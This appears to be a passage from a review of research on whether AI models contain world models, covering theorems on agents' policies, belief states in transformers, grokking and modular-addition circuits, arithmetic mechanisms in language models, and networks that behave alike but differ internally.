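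An imperfect agent can choose the worse bet only when the two bets have similar chances of success. If δ is 0.5, the worse bet must have at least half the better one's chance. With ten pushes, the agent could choose wrongly at r = 2 or r = 3, but not at r = 1 or r = 4, where one bet has an 85% chance of success. We can still estimate roughly how often the door opens from the agent's choices.

Each push counts as two sub-goals and the initial choice as one more, so 100 pushes make a goal of depth 201. With δ = 0.1, the error bound for the door at that depth is 0.048. Quadrupling the number of pushes halves the bound to 0.024. Rare events are harder to recover. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the bound at depth 201 is 0.0033, more than three times the probability itself, so a fairly competent agent may contain almost no information about the event.

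The result depends on long goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent only ever has to reach the right state with its next action, nobody can recover any of the probabilities from its choices, even if it acts perfectly. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that is.

They tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The average error of the recovered probabilities nevertheless fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

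### Randomness and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random. The extended version requires δ < 1/2, because an agent that chooses between the two bets by tossing a coin gets at least half the best possible success rate without knowing anything about the door.

Cifuentes also simplifies the goals to a choice between r openings in a row and s failures in a row. For the door, one opening has a probability of 0.3, three failures 0.343 and four failures 0.240. If an agent prefers three failures to one opening, but one opening to four failures, its choices show that the probability of an opening lies between about 0.276 and 0.318. For agents that choose deterministically, the error of this method shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the original 1/√n.

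The theorem also holds when the agent can't fully observe the environment, even when all states look the same to it. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the goals in the proof have no time limit, so the agent can achieve them by moving at random until it happens to do the right thing often enough. It needs to know about the environment only to choose its bet. Cifuentes points out that the agent may even achieve a goal without noticing. If the goals concerned what the agent observes instead of the true states, an agent that saw the same thing everywhere could perform perfectly without knowing any of the probabilities.

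The theorem also assumes the same standard of success on every goal up to a given depth. In *World Models in Pieces* (2026), Lu, Wu and colleagues prove that no imperfect agent whose actions depend only on its goal and the current state can maintain such a standard at all depths. They look at one transition at a time and bound the error for those on which the agent does well. This is more realistic, since an agent may understand some parts of its environment and not others. But their procedure for certifying a transition needs the transition's true probability as an input, so it can check what an agent knows about an environment we already understand but can't by itself discover facts about a new one.

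### From the policy to the inside of the agent

The theorem recovers probabilities from the agent's policy, which is its choice of action for each situation and goal. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses a world model, for instance to plan.

The theorem doesn't even exclude a lookup table. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions. With 100 bets for each, a table of the preferred bets would take up only 25 kilobytes. An agent with this table and a simple routine for carrying out the pushes could pass every test in the proof. The table would not record that the door opens 30% of the time. An outsider could calculate that figure from the point where the entries change, but the agent never would.

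Ruling out a lookup table also requires the capacity argument. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no agent could store a separate action for each. An agent competent on all of them therefore can't be a lookup table and very probably reuses parts. The theorem also shows that its policy must contain information about the environment's probabilities. This meets only one of the two conditions for internal states to track the subject matter, since the agent must also use states that carry this information.

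Other work in 2026 examines what an agent must keep in memory. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) also reduces prediction to bets, and shows that an agent that does well on average without observing everything must have a memory that works somewhat like a set of beliefs about what it can't see. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that receive only their own history, so anything they have learned about the environment must be in memory. These results are closer to claims about internal states, but for a transformer the text so far can serve as the memory, as it does with the Myhill-Nerode theorem.

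Language models fit the theorem's assumptions only in special cases. A model that plays a board game with dice, or operates a known piece of software, acts in an environment with definite transition probabilities, so researchers could offer it bets and compare the recovered probabilities with the true ones. Ordinary conversation, however, has no agreed list of states. The theorem also requires success on long goals, and models tend to do worse on longer tasks. Finally, models learn mainly by predicting text, and Zhu (2026) warns in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that this does not guarantee accurate predictions about the effects of unfamiliar actions.

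### Belief states in transformers

A theory of optimal prediction for hidden Markov processes comes closer to how language models learn. These processes produce tokens while moving between states that an observer can't see. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that repeatedly produces 0, then 1, then either 0 or 1 at random.

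An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees 01 knows that the random digit comes next. An observer who sees 10 can't tell whether the 1 or the 0 was the random digit. After either 01 or 10, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The following digit is certain to be 0 if the observer saw 01, but has a 75% chance of being 1 if the observer saw 10. A predictor that treated 01 and 10 as the same would therefore make worse predictions one step later.

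The belief state is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer gives to the hidden states. Histories with different futures require different belief states, much as beginnings with different continuations require different states of an automaton. Shai and colleagues explain that a recurrent network has to preserve these differences to predict as well as possible, because it carries a single state forward. This was only a hypothesis for transformers, so they looked for belief states inside small transformers.

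One process generates two random digits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next digit. The researchers fitted a linear map from a trained transformer's activations to these belief states. Distances between the true belief states explained 95% of the variation in distances between the map's estimates of them, while distances between next-digit probabilities explained only 31%. The match appeared only when the researchers combined activations from all layers. For another process, the theory predicted a fractal pattern of belief states, and the researchers found it in the last layer.

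The transformers had therefore kept information about the future that they didn't need to predict the next digit. But optimal prediction doesn't require a transformer to represent belief states linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the three-digit task perfectly without doing so. They also didn't test how their transformers updated the beliefs. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found that attention carries out a partial version of the update in parallel. A transformer's design therefore affects how it updates beliefs, even where the theory correctly predicts what information it holds.

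Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text closer to ordinary language. One model generated the text while a hidden variable with eight values pushed its activations in one of eight directions. The variable usually kept its value from one token to the next and otherwise moved to a neighbouring value on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a model with 110 million weights on this text alone. A linear map from its activations explained 49% of the variation in the ideal observer's beliefs. The figure was 41% on the same documents for a model trained on text in which the variable could jump to any value. Most of the match therefore came from recognising the eight influences on the text, and only a small part came from learning how the variable moved.

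Both experiments measured what information the activations carried. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, also tested whether models use it. They gave six open language models, with up to about 9 billion weights, long strings of letters from 40 hidden Markov processes, 30 of them newly designed. The models had to work out each process from the prompt. At the best layer, a linear map explained 83% to 99% of the variation in the belief states. Yet the outputs of one 9-billion-weight model were typically only as accurate as those of a rule that looks at the last four or so letters, so its behaviour alone could not have ruled out such a rule.

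The researchers then replaced the belief information at the last ten positions with the beliefs that would follow from a different history. The models' predictions shifted to fit the new beliefs, especially when the replacement was in the last third of the layers. Inserting random beliefs didn't produce these predictions. This is good evidence that some internal states track the hidden process, at least for the processes tested, which Balcells and colleagues chose partly because they were fairly predictable. But a belief state determines the probabilities of the next letter, so the replacement may have worked only by changing those probabilities. Whether the models use the rest of the belief state for later predictions is still unresolved.

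### Generating a language without identifying it

A theorem about learning languages limits what we can infer from fluent output. Suppose a learner knows that an unknown language is on a list of infinite languages, and the list may also be infinite. An adversary shows the learner strings from the language in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that, for many such lists, no learner can be sure of eventually settling on the right language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) that, for every such list, a learner can still eventually produce only strings that belong to the language and that it has not been shown.

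An example with integers in place of strings shows how this is possible. One language contains all the integers. Each of the others contains every integer from some lower limit upwards, such as −5, −4, −3, .... A learner that always adds 1 to the largest number it has seen or produced never makes a mistake.

Identifying the language is impossible. The adversary can show numbers from −1 upwards until the learner guesses that −1 is the lowest number, then add −2 and continue until the learner guesses −2, and so on. If the learner keeps adjusting its guess, the adversary ends up listing all the integers, and the learner never settles on that answer. If the learner stops adjusting, it is wrong about some language on the list.

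In the general proof, the learner discards languages that conflict with the strings it has seen, then looks for a remaining language that lies entirely within every remaining language earlier on the list. The true language eventually passes this test. From then on, any language further down the list that also passes must lie within the true one, so the learner can produce its strings without error. But the learner may use a smaller and smaller part of the true language.

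The learner that adds 1 isn't a lookup table, and it reuses the same step every time. But it has no information about the lower limit, which is all that distinguishes one language from another. Endless valid output can therefore support the two weaker conclusions without showing that a system's states track what defines the language, or that it runs the algorithm that defines it. Choosing how the output begins doesn't solve the problem in general, because Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove a version of their theorem in which the adversary also supplies prompts. Asking whether given strings are valid is a more demanding test. To answer correctly for every whole number, a system would have to distinguish the numbers above the limit from those below it.

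## What was found inside networks that generalize

Besides proving theorems about behaviour, researchers can look inside a network that generalizes and study how it gets its answers. They have done this most thoroughly for small transformers that do arithmetic, and partly for language models with billions of weights.

### Addition modulo 113

Beckmann and Queloz recount that a researcher discovered grokking, the delay between memorizing and generalizing, after forgetting to stop a training run before a holiday.

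Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside a network that groks. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. The training data contained 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other 70% rose to nearly 100%. The network had about 226,000 weights, enough to store a table of all 12,769 answers even at Song and Ye's low figure for capacity, so we can't tell from its size alone whether it used one.

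The network does modular addition by arranging the numbers on a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adding their angles. With a modulus of 7, neighbouring numbers are 360° ÷ 7 = 51.4° apart. The number 5 is then at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°, which add up to 462.9°. That is one full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2, which is the remainder when 5 + 4 = 9 is divided by 7. Adding angles gives the remainder because a full turn leads back to 0.

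The network represents each number by the sine and cosine of its angle. It combines two numbers with the formula cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the corresponding formula for sin(x + y). It then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the total, which is 1 for the right answer and less for all others.

On a circle of 113 numbers, however, the right answer's neighbours score 0.998, so a little noise could lead to a mistake. The network solves this by adding up the scores from several circles with different step sizes. The table shows how a second circle helps with 5 + 4 modulo 7.

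| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of 51.4° | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Steps of 102.9° | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The trained network used five circles. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6.

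Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. They found that 433 of its 512 feedforward neurons each closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single circle. Replacing these neurons' activations with the formulas' values didn't change the network's accuracy. Removing the five circles reduced performance to chance, while removing everything else slightly improved it. The states on these circles therefore carry information about the numbers, and the network uses it to answer.

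The researchers also tracked the mechanism as it developed. During the first 1,400 passes the network memorized. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes it built the rotation mechanism and gradually came to rely on it for the training pairs, but its predictions for new pairs hardly improved. Those predictions improved suddenly afterward, as weight decay removed the memorized answers. For thousands of passes, then, the network contained general structure that didn't show in its test results, so poor results on new inputs are weaker evidence against structure than they seem.

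### A second algorithm for the same task

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained similar transformers on addition modulo 59. A standard transformer used the rotation algorithm, which they call the Clock. They fixed the attention in another to treat both numbers alike, and it used a method they call the Pizza.

The Pizza network also puts the numbers on circles, but it averages the positions of the two numbers being added. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint of 12 and 4. Both pairs add up to 4 o'clock. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the line determines the sum. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums differ.

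The network was less confident about pairs of numbers that were nearly opposite each other on a circle, and this weakness revealed its method. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the network's output scores, while the Clock formula explained only 75%. The share of sums the network got right rose from 33% with one circle to 91% with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

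McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, reply that both networks carry out the same algorithm at a more abstract level. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to candidates that are close together on one circle, and the network picks the number that fits all the groups. They compare this with the Chinese remainder theorem, under which, for example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. In both kinds of network, and in networks without attention, the number of circles grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as the paper's theory predicts. Whether the networks run one algorithm or two therefore depends on how much detail we count as part of an algorithm, which has to be settled before claiming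 that a model runs a particular one.

Researchers can also miss structure by looking for it in the wrong form. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines a transformer that had learned to multiply modulo a prime number. In earlier work, multiplication had seemed to need circles of every step size, which suggested a much messier mechanism. But the nonzero numbers modulo a prime can also be written as powers of a single number, so that multiplying two of them means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3⁶, and both 8 and 3⁶ leave a remainder of 1. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, only a few circles remain, which shows that the network multiplies by adding exponents.

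### The race between memorizing and generalizing

If a network replaces thousands of memorized answers with one mechanism, its weights should become easier to describe. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, using the four basic arithmetic operations modulo 113. Compressing the weights directly shows little, because they are full of random noise from the start of training. So they first rounded and simplified the weights as far as they could without changing the loss by more than a fixed amount, then compressed the result with bzip2, an ordinary file compressor. This gave files 30 to 40 times smaller.

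Measured this way, complexity rose while the networks memorized and fell as they began to generalize. Networks trained without weight decay or any other pressure towards simplicity also memorized the training pairs, but they stayed complex and never generalized.

The training method explains part of the fall, since it favored weights that are easy to simplify. The result is still hard to reconcile with a network that keeps all its memorized answers and merely adds a rule, and it agrees with what Nanda and colleagues saw inside their networks. But it is not a guarantee. DeMoss and colleagues use a bound similar to the Occam bound. With a training set of about 2,550 pairs, their bound is informative only for networks that can be described in a few thousand bits, and none of their networks was that simple.

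Small networks sometimes generalize without memorizing first, as some of Song and Ye's did on modular division. To explain this, Song and Ye measured how long networks of each size take to learn division well enough to answer new problems, and how long they take to memorize the same amount of random labels. Memorization time depended mainly on how much of the network's capacity the labels filled. Their fitted formula gives about 37 passes for labels that fill a tenth of the capacity and about 1,000 for labels that fill 40%. Larger networks therefore memorize a given training set much faster. Generalization time also falls with size, but less steeply, so networks above a certain size grok, meaning they memorize first and generalize later.

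Across ten primes, the network size at which the two times were equal had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which every run began to show a delay, but it was typically about 48% too high. Song and Ye's formulas also predicted that no network of any size would consistently grok for primes above about 168. This was roughly right, as they found five exceptions, the largest at 191, and none at the three larger primes they tested.

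The amount of training data also affects how soon a network generalizes. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained simple networks on modular arithmetic in 384 configurations. Doubling the data made the networks generalize about four times sooner, while doubling their width made them generalize only 1.2 times sooner.

These experiments support the premise that training finds solutions with reusable parts, but only under certain conditions. Without weight decay or something similar, networks trained on these tasks can keep a memorized solution indefinitely. The experiments also repeat a small data set hundreds or thousands of times. A language model is trained on most passages far fewer times, so we can't assume it goes through the same stages.

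### Addition in language models

Language models learn addition from ordinary text, and researchers have mostly used short numbers to study how they do it. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) tested three models with 6 to 8 billion weights on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama 3.1 got 98% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia 77.2%. Any of these models could easily store a table of 10,000 sums, so the scores are weak evidence of how they add.

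Inside the models, the researchers again found numbers arranged on circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100, along with a straight line that represents overall size. They call this combination a helix. A number's position on the circle of 10 gives its last digit, and its position on the circle of 2 shows whether it is even. For 36 + 59, the angles on the circle of 10 are 216° and 324°, which add up to one full turn plus 180°, so the sum ends in 5. On the circle of 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95. If noise shifted that total by up to 10° either way, the answer could be anything from 93 to 97, but only 95 ends in 5.

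To test whether the models use this arrangement, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activations for a number with a fitted helix, which has only nine components. For addition, this restored most of the effect of the full activations, and it restored more than a general-purpose summary of the same size. The general-purpose summary worked better for three other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so the helix doesn't fully describe how these models represent numbers. In GPT-J, attention in layers 9 to 14 brings the two numbers together, feedforward layers 14 to 18 form the helix of the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. The researchers couldn't isolate how layers 14 to 18 combine the two helices, and they acknowledge that rotation may be only one of several methods the models use.

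Nikankin and colleagues, who found the "bag of heuristics", examined two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia, and two versions of Llama 3. In the 8-billion-weight version, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough for nearly all of the model's performance on a given arithmetic operation. The researchers could match 91% of these neurons to simple patterns, such as an even first number or an answer within a certain range. Accuracy was 95% before any neurons were switched off. Switching off all neurons of one type lowered it by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems that type applied to. Switching off the neurons whose patterns fitted a particular problem lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of others.

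The model's mistakes were consistent with this account. Problems it got wrong matched more of these neurons than problems it got right, but the neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. In Pythia, the same kind of mechanism was already operating early in training and grew gradually, with no sign of a sudden switch like the one in grokking.

The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to even numbers is responding to position on the circle with period 2, and one that responds to answers ending in 5 is responding to position on the circle with period 10. Many of the heuristics could therefore be parts of the rotation mechanism, observed in individual neurons. Nikankin and colleagues consider number circles only part of the explanation, and neurons that respond to a range of answers do look more like separate rules. The studies don't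 settle whether the neurons carry out one method or just have separate effects that together produce the right answer often enough. Both studies used models that treat a short number as a single token, so neither shows how a model adds numbers digit by digit.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found something between the two in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. For 36 + 59, one path through the model estimated the sum, while another computed that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95. The second path works like a small lookup table for last digits and is used for every sum with those endings. When researchers asked the model how it got its answer, it described carrying the 1, as a textbook would. A model's explanation of its own method is therefore poor evidence about its mechanism.

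The clearest cases in this group of a model reusing such a mechanism come from two 2026 papers, where the same parts do the same job in problems that look quite different. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examines how Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, answers questions about hours, days and months. To find the time six hours after 21:00, the model uses its ordinary base-10 addition to get 27 and then converts that to 3, rather than adding on a circle of 24 hours as a small network trained on that task might. The researchers isolated 28 neurons involved in this shared mechanism. *Assign and Add* (2026) finds that a small transformer uses the same circles to add numbers whether the numbers appear directly or as the values of letters.

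However, finding circles in a model does not show that the model calculates with them. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that periodic number codes appear in many kinds of language models, but that only some combinations of data, design and training arrange the codes so that a simple readout can separate the numbers. It also cites a finding that months and years form similar curves in word2vec, a simpler method that gives each word a fixed vector based on the words around it. Circles can therefore arise from patterns in how people write about numbers, so the experiments that change the circles are important for testing whether a model uses them to calculate.

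### Accurate predictions without the expected structure

Some networks predict very well without the structure people expected. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives from two masses and the distance between them. A network that already used this law should have learned the new task easily, but the transformer predicted the forces badly. The formula that best fitted its predictions made no physical sense, and it changed with the sample of solar systems.

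This is good evidence that the network wasn't using Newton's law in a form it could apply elsewhere, but weaker evidence that it had learned nothing about planets. Kepler's laws predict positions about as well without referring to forces, so training on positions did little to make the network learn about them. It may still have exploited regularities in the motion itself, so its method need not be shallow compression. It might also contain information about forces that brief further training fails to bring out. The experiment examines the mechanism only indirectly, through how the network learns, much as Davies tested speakers by how they revise what they know.

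Transformers trained on the board game Othello show that a network can keep track of what it models by using a collection of narrow rules. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained one to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board. They could read the positions of the pieces from its activations. When they edited those activations to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in that position. Nikankin and colleagues cite later work which found that the network tracks the board with many separate heuristics. Each covers a small part of the board, so the network seems to have no general procedure for turning over pieces.

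Enough local rules can cover nearly everything that happens on a board of 64 squares, but no finite set of them can cover sums of every length. Vafa and colleagues also trained Othello networks further to reproduce the whole board. The networks often got some squares wrong, but the boards they produced tended to allow the same legal moves as the real ones. They had kept the information needed to predict the next move and were less accurate about the rest of the board.

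Language models can also fail to reverse facts about people. In 2023 Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. Some of this difference could come from the training text, which mentions such families far more often in articles about the celebrity. So they also trained models on invented facts stated in only one direction. When asked in the other direction, the models assigned the right name no more probability than a random one.

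Lampinen and colleagues, whose Plato example shows the same gap, also include failures to combine two separately learned facts or to use a fact learned in another language. Models can reverse a relation that is in their input, so a system that could retrieve the original training example and add it to the input did better. Still, some models that had seen only a function's code in training could later work out its results, although success rates in such studies are usually low. A single model can thus have a general procedure for reversing relations and still store many facts in a form that this procedure can't use.

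Shani, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared how models and people group words. They used classic psychological experiments covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture. People don't treat the members of a category as equal, and consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. The researchers grouped each model's word vectors into clusters and scored the clusters by

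complexity + β × distortion,

where complexity is the number of bits that the grouping keeps about individual items, distortion is how much the items within a group differ, and β sets the balance between them. Lower scores are better. The models' groups broadly matched human categories, but the models captured differences in typicality poorly. By this measure they also compressed more efficiently than people did.

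Shani and colleagues conclude that people give up some compression to keep distinctions that are useful in different situations. That is plausible, and it counts against assuming that the best compressor understands the most. But the comparison between people and models depends on how one measures distortion. If the distances come from a model's own vectors, clusters computed from those vectors have an advantage over categories that people formed for other purposes.

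### Which conclusions the cases support

The four conclusions that people draw from behaviour fare very differently across these cases.

| Case | Not just a lookup table | Reuses parts | States track the subject | Runs a particular algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition, small transformers | yes | yes | yes | yes, but either Clock or Pizza |
| Short sums in language models | yes | yes | yes: last digits and approximate size | disputed |
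| Planetary orbits | yes | very likely | unclear, with no sign of forces | not Newton's law |
| Othello | yes | yes | yes, as far as legal moves require | many local rules |
| Facts learned in one direction | not shown | not between the two directions | partly | none shown |
| Word categories | not tested | not tested | broad categories, but little typicality | not tested |

When networks had to handle new cases, the two weaker conclusions held up well. The networks' states also tended to track the subject, but mainly in the respects that the training task rewarded. An Othello network didn't need to represent every square, and a network that predicts positions didn't need to represent forces. So before we infer from a model's good predictions that it represents some quantity, we should ask how much worse its predictions would be without that representation. The algorithm was hardest to establish.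 Researchers identified it with confidence only in tiny networks, and even there they had to intervene in the network's activations and choose a level of description.

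## Networks with the same outputs and different mechanisms

The Clock and Pizza networks added numbers by different methods, but their outputs also differed slightly, because the Pizza network assigned lower probability to its answers for some sums. Other researchers have compared networks whose outputs match much more closely, which better tests how much mechanisms can differ when behaviour is the same.

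### Two networks that draw one skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture, which is therefore a complete record of the network's behaviour at that resolution. Each hidden neuron also has one value for each pixel. The researchers coloured the pixels by that value to make a picture for each neuron, so they could see how the skull forms layer by layer.

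The first network came from Picbreeder, a website that showed visitors 15 pictures at a time. Visitors chose the ones they liked, and the site made altered copies of the networks that had generated them. Left-right symmetry appeared early in the skull's ancestry, then something like a face, and later the skull. To make the second network, Kumar and colleagues rearranged the first into ordinary layers, replaced its weights with random ones, and used gradient descent, the usual training method, to train it to reproduce the skull.

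The two networks produce skulls that look the same, but pictures of their neurons look different. In the evolved network, symmetry appears in the early layers, and different neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show irregular patterns, and the two halves of the image don't match until the output layer.

Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organization a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several separate places. It is entangled because features that should vary independently affect one another. Both problems showed up when single weights in the trained network were changed, which distorted the whole skull and almost always broke its symmetry. In the evolved network, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth and changing another made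 the skull wink, while the rest of the picture stayed in order. Evans's two descriptions of one language differ in a similar way, since one includes a single state that is used for ten sentences and the other has no such state.

Kumar and colleagues still found disorder when they looked for a tidy structure spread over combinations of neurons in the trained network. They plotted the combinations that accounted for most of the variation, and they changed many weights at once in random directions. They got similar results with images of a butterfly and an apple, and with a more standard type of neuron.

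Their broader hypothesis is that training towards a fixed goal tends to produce fractured and entangled representations, perhaps even in large language models. The evidence for language models is much more limited. GPT-3 correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as 9 things in all three trials, but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals every time. This suggests it didn't use one procedure for both sums. GPT-4 gets such sums right whatever the objects are. As Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, it may have acquired a single procedure, or it may just have enough separate ones to cover every case people try.

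### Telling the networks apart by further training

A hidden difference can affect what a network does later. Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested this in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* with the absolute value function, which returns 3 for both 3 and −3. They built networks by hand in which one weight could change the slope on both sides of zero, and compared them with ordinary trained networks. They then trained each network towards a slightly different slope and back to the original many times, using only positive inputs.

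The hand-built networks kept much more of their original accuracy on negative inputs, and Picbreeder networks had a similar advantage over trained copies. In an entangled network, weights that adjust the positive side also affect the negative side in unrelated ways, so the damage accumulates. But too large a change of slope could break even a hand-built network's symmetry.

This is close to Davies's test of how speakers revise what they know. It also allows two networks with the same outputs today to differ in behaviour, if "behaviour" includes how they respond to further training. Someone who can only query a finished model can't test for that difference.

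### Different circuits for the same task

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks on parity. Recurrent networks carry a hidden state from one symbol to the next. Each network had six hidden units and reached 100% accuracy on six-digit strings of 0s and 1s.

To find out which units carried the answer, the researchers had a network read two different beginnings. They replaced some units' values after the first beginning with the same units' values after the second, then had the network read an ending. Suppose the beginnings are 110 and 100 and the ending is 010. The string 110010 contains an odd number of 1s, and 100010 an even number. If the replaced units carry the parity so far, the network should now answer "even" for the first string. The researchers tried every set of units on all 512 combinations of beginnings and endings.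 The smallest set that worked more than 90% of the time had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

They ran a similar test on GPT-2 small and on five models of the same design that differed from one another only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance details of training. The models had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and all six chose the right name at least 98.9% of the time. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens. GPT-2 small needed three heads to carry the answer. In each of the other five models, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads was enough, and no two models used the same pair.

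These differences are real but smaller than they sound. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, because swapping two heads along with their weights doesn't change what the model computes. One head of the pair was in the same layer in all five models, and the other was one or two layers later, which suggests that the pairs split the task in a similar way. The number of heads needed also depends on the threshold. If a set has to work more than 95% of the time, two of the five models need three heads. In one model, the number needed at that threshold rose from two to three and fell back to two during the second half of training, with little change in accuracy.

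### A twin without loops

He and colleagues also constructed two tiny networks that a tester can't distinguish by setting one unit and reading an output two steps later. One has four units, each of which computes the parity of the other three with occasional errors. The other is a chain in which each unit copies the one before, also with errors. In the first network, the starting values of the other three units each enter the calculation twice and cancel out, so the input is the only starting value that affects the output. With suitable error rates, the output equals the input 57.8% of the time in both networks, so repeating the test gives no evidence for either one. Recording one internal unit distinguishes them with odds of about 20 to 1 after some 17 trials. A less restricted behavioural test would also distinguish them eventually, because their outputs differ after one step or three.

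The researchers then prove that, for any chosen number of steps T, every recurrent network has a twin without loops that behaves identically up to step T. If the original has n units, the twin has T + 1 layers of n units each, or n(T + 1) units in total. The first layer holds the starting state. Each unit in a later layer applies the rule of the corresponding original unit to the layer before, so each later layer reproduces one step of the original. The construction also works when a new symbol arrives at every step, as long as each layer receives its own symbol.

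For a six-unit parity network run for a million steps, the twin has about six million units. A lookup table for strings of a million symbols would need 2^1,000,000 entries. The twin's size grows only in proportion to the length of the input, so the argument that a table would be too large does little to rule out the twin. The twin uses the same regularity as the original network, but it stores a separate copy of the rule for each of the million steps. It is fractured in Kumar and colleagues' sense, because correcting the rule in one layer leaves the other layers unchanged.

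No loop-free twin of fixed size could match a parity network at every length. In a network of m units without loops, a signal can pass through each unit only once, so after m steps no trace of the first symbol remains. Parity depends on the first symbol however long the string is, so a system of fixed size that computes it correctly at every length must have a loop. But a loop-free twin of fixed size can match the original network indefinitely if the original retains no trace of its input after a fixed number of steps. Noise has nearly the same effect. In the four-unit network of He and colleagues, the output would equal the input only 50.005% of the time after ten steps, so a twin that gave random outputs from then on would be very hard to detect.

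A transformer has no loops within a single pass, but this argument does not apply to it because its memory grows with the text. When it writes out its steps, it also takes its own output as input, which forms a loop outside the weights.

### Freedom inside the hidden layers

*PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space* (Honavar, Keshri and colleagues, 2026) points out that all settings of the weights that produce the same outputs have the same expected loss, so we can't tell from low error on new inputs which of these settings a network has.

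In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out exactly how much two-layer linear networks, which only multiply their inputs by weights and add up the results, can differ internally while giving the same outputs. For example, a network can add two numbers by copying both into its hidden layer and summing them at the output. Given 3 and 5, its hidden layer holds (3, 5). Another network computes the sum in the first layer, holds (8, 5), and passes on the 8. Both networks give the right answer for every pair of numbers. In general, one can apply any reversible transformation to the hidden layer and undo it in the next set of weights.

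The freedom is large enough that Braun and colleagues could choose weights that arranged a task's items in the shape of an elephant in the hidden layer, while the network still solved the task perfectly. They also altered a nonlinear network that classified handwritten digits so that its activations for 1,024 pictures formed an image of two elephants, without changing its predicted labels for the training pictures.

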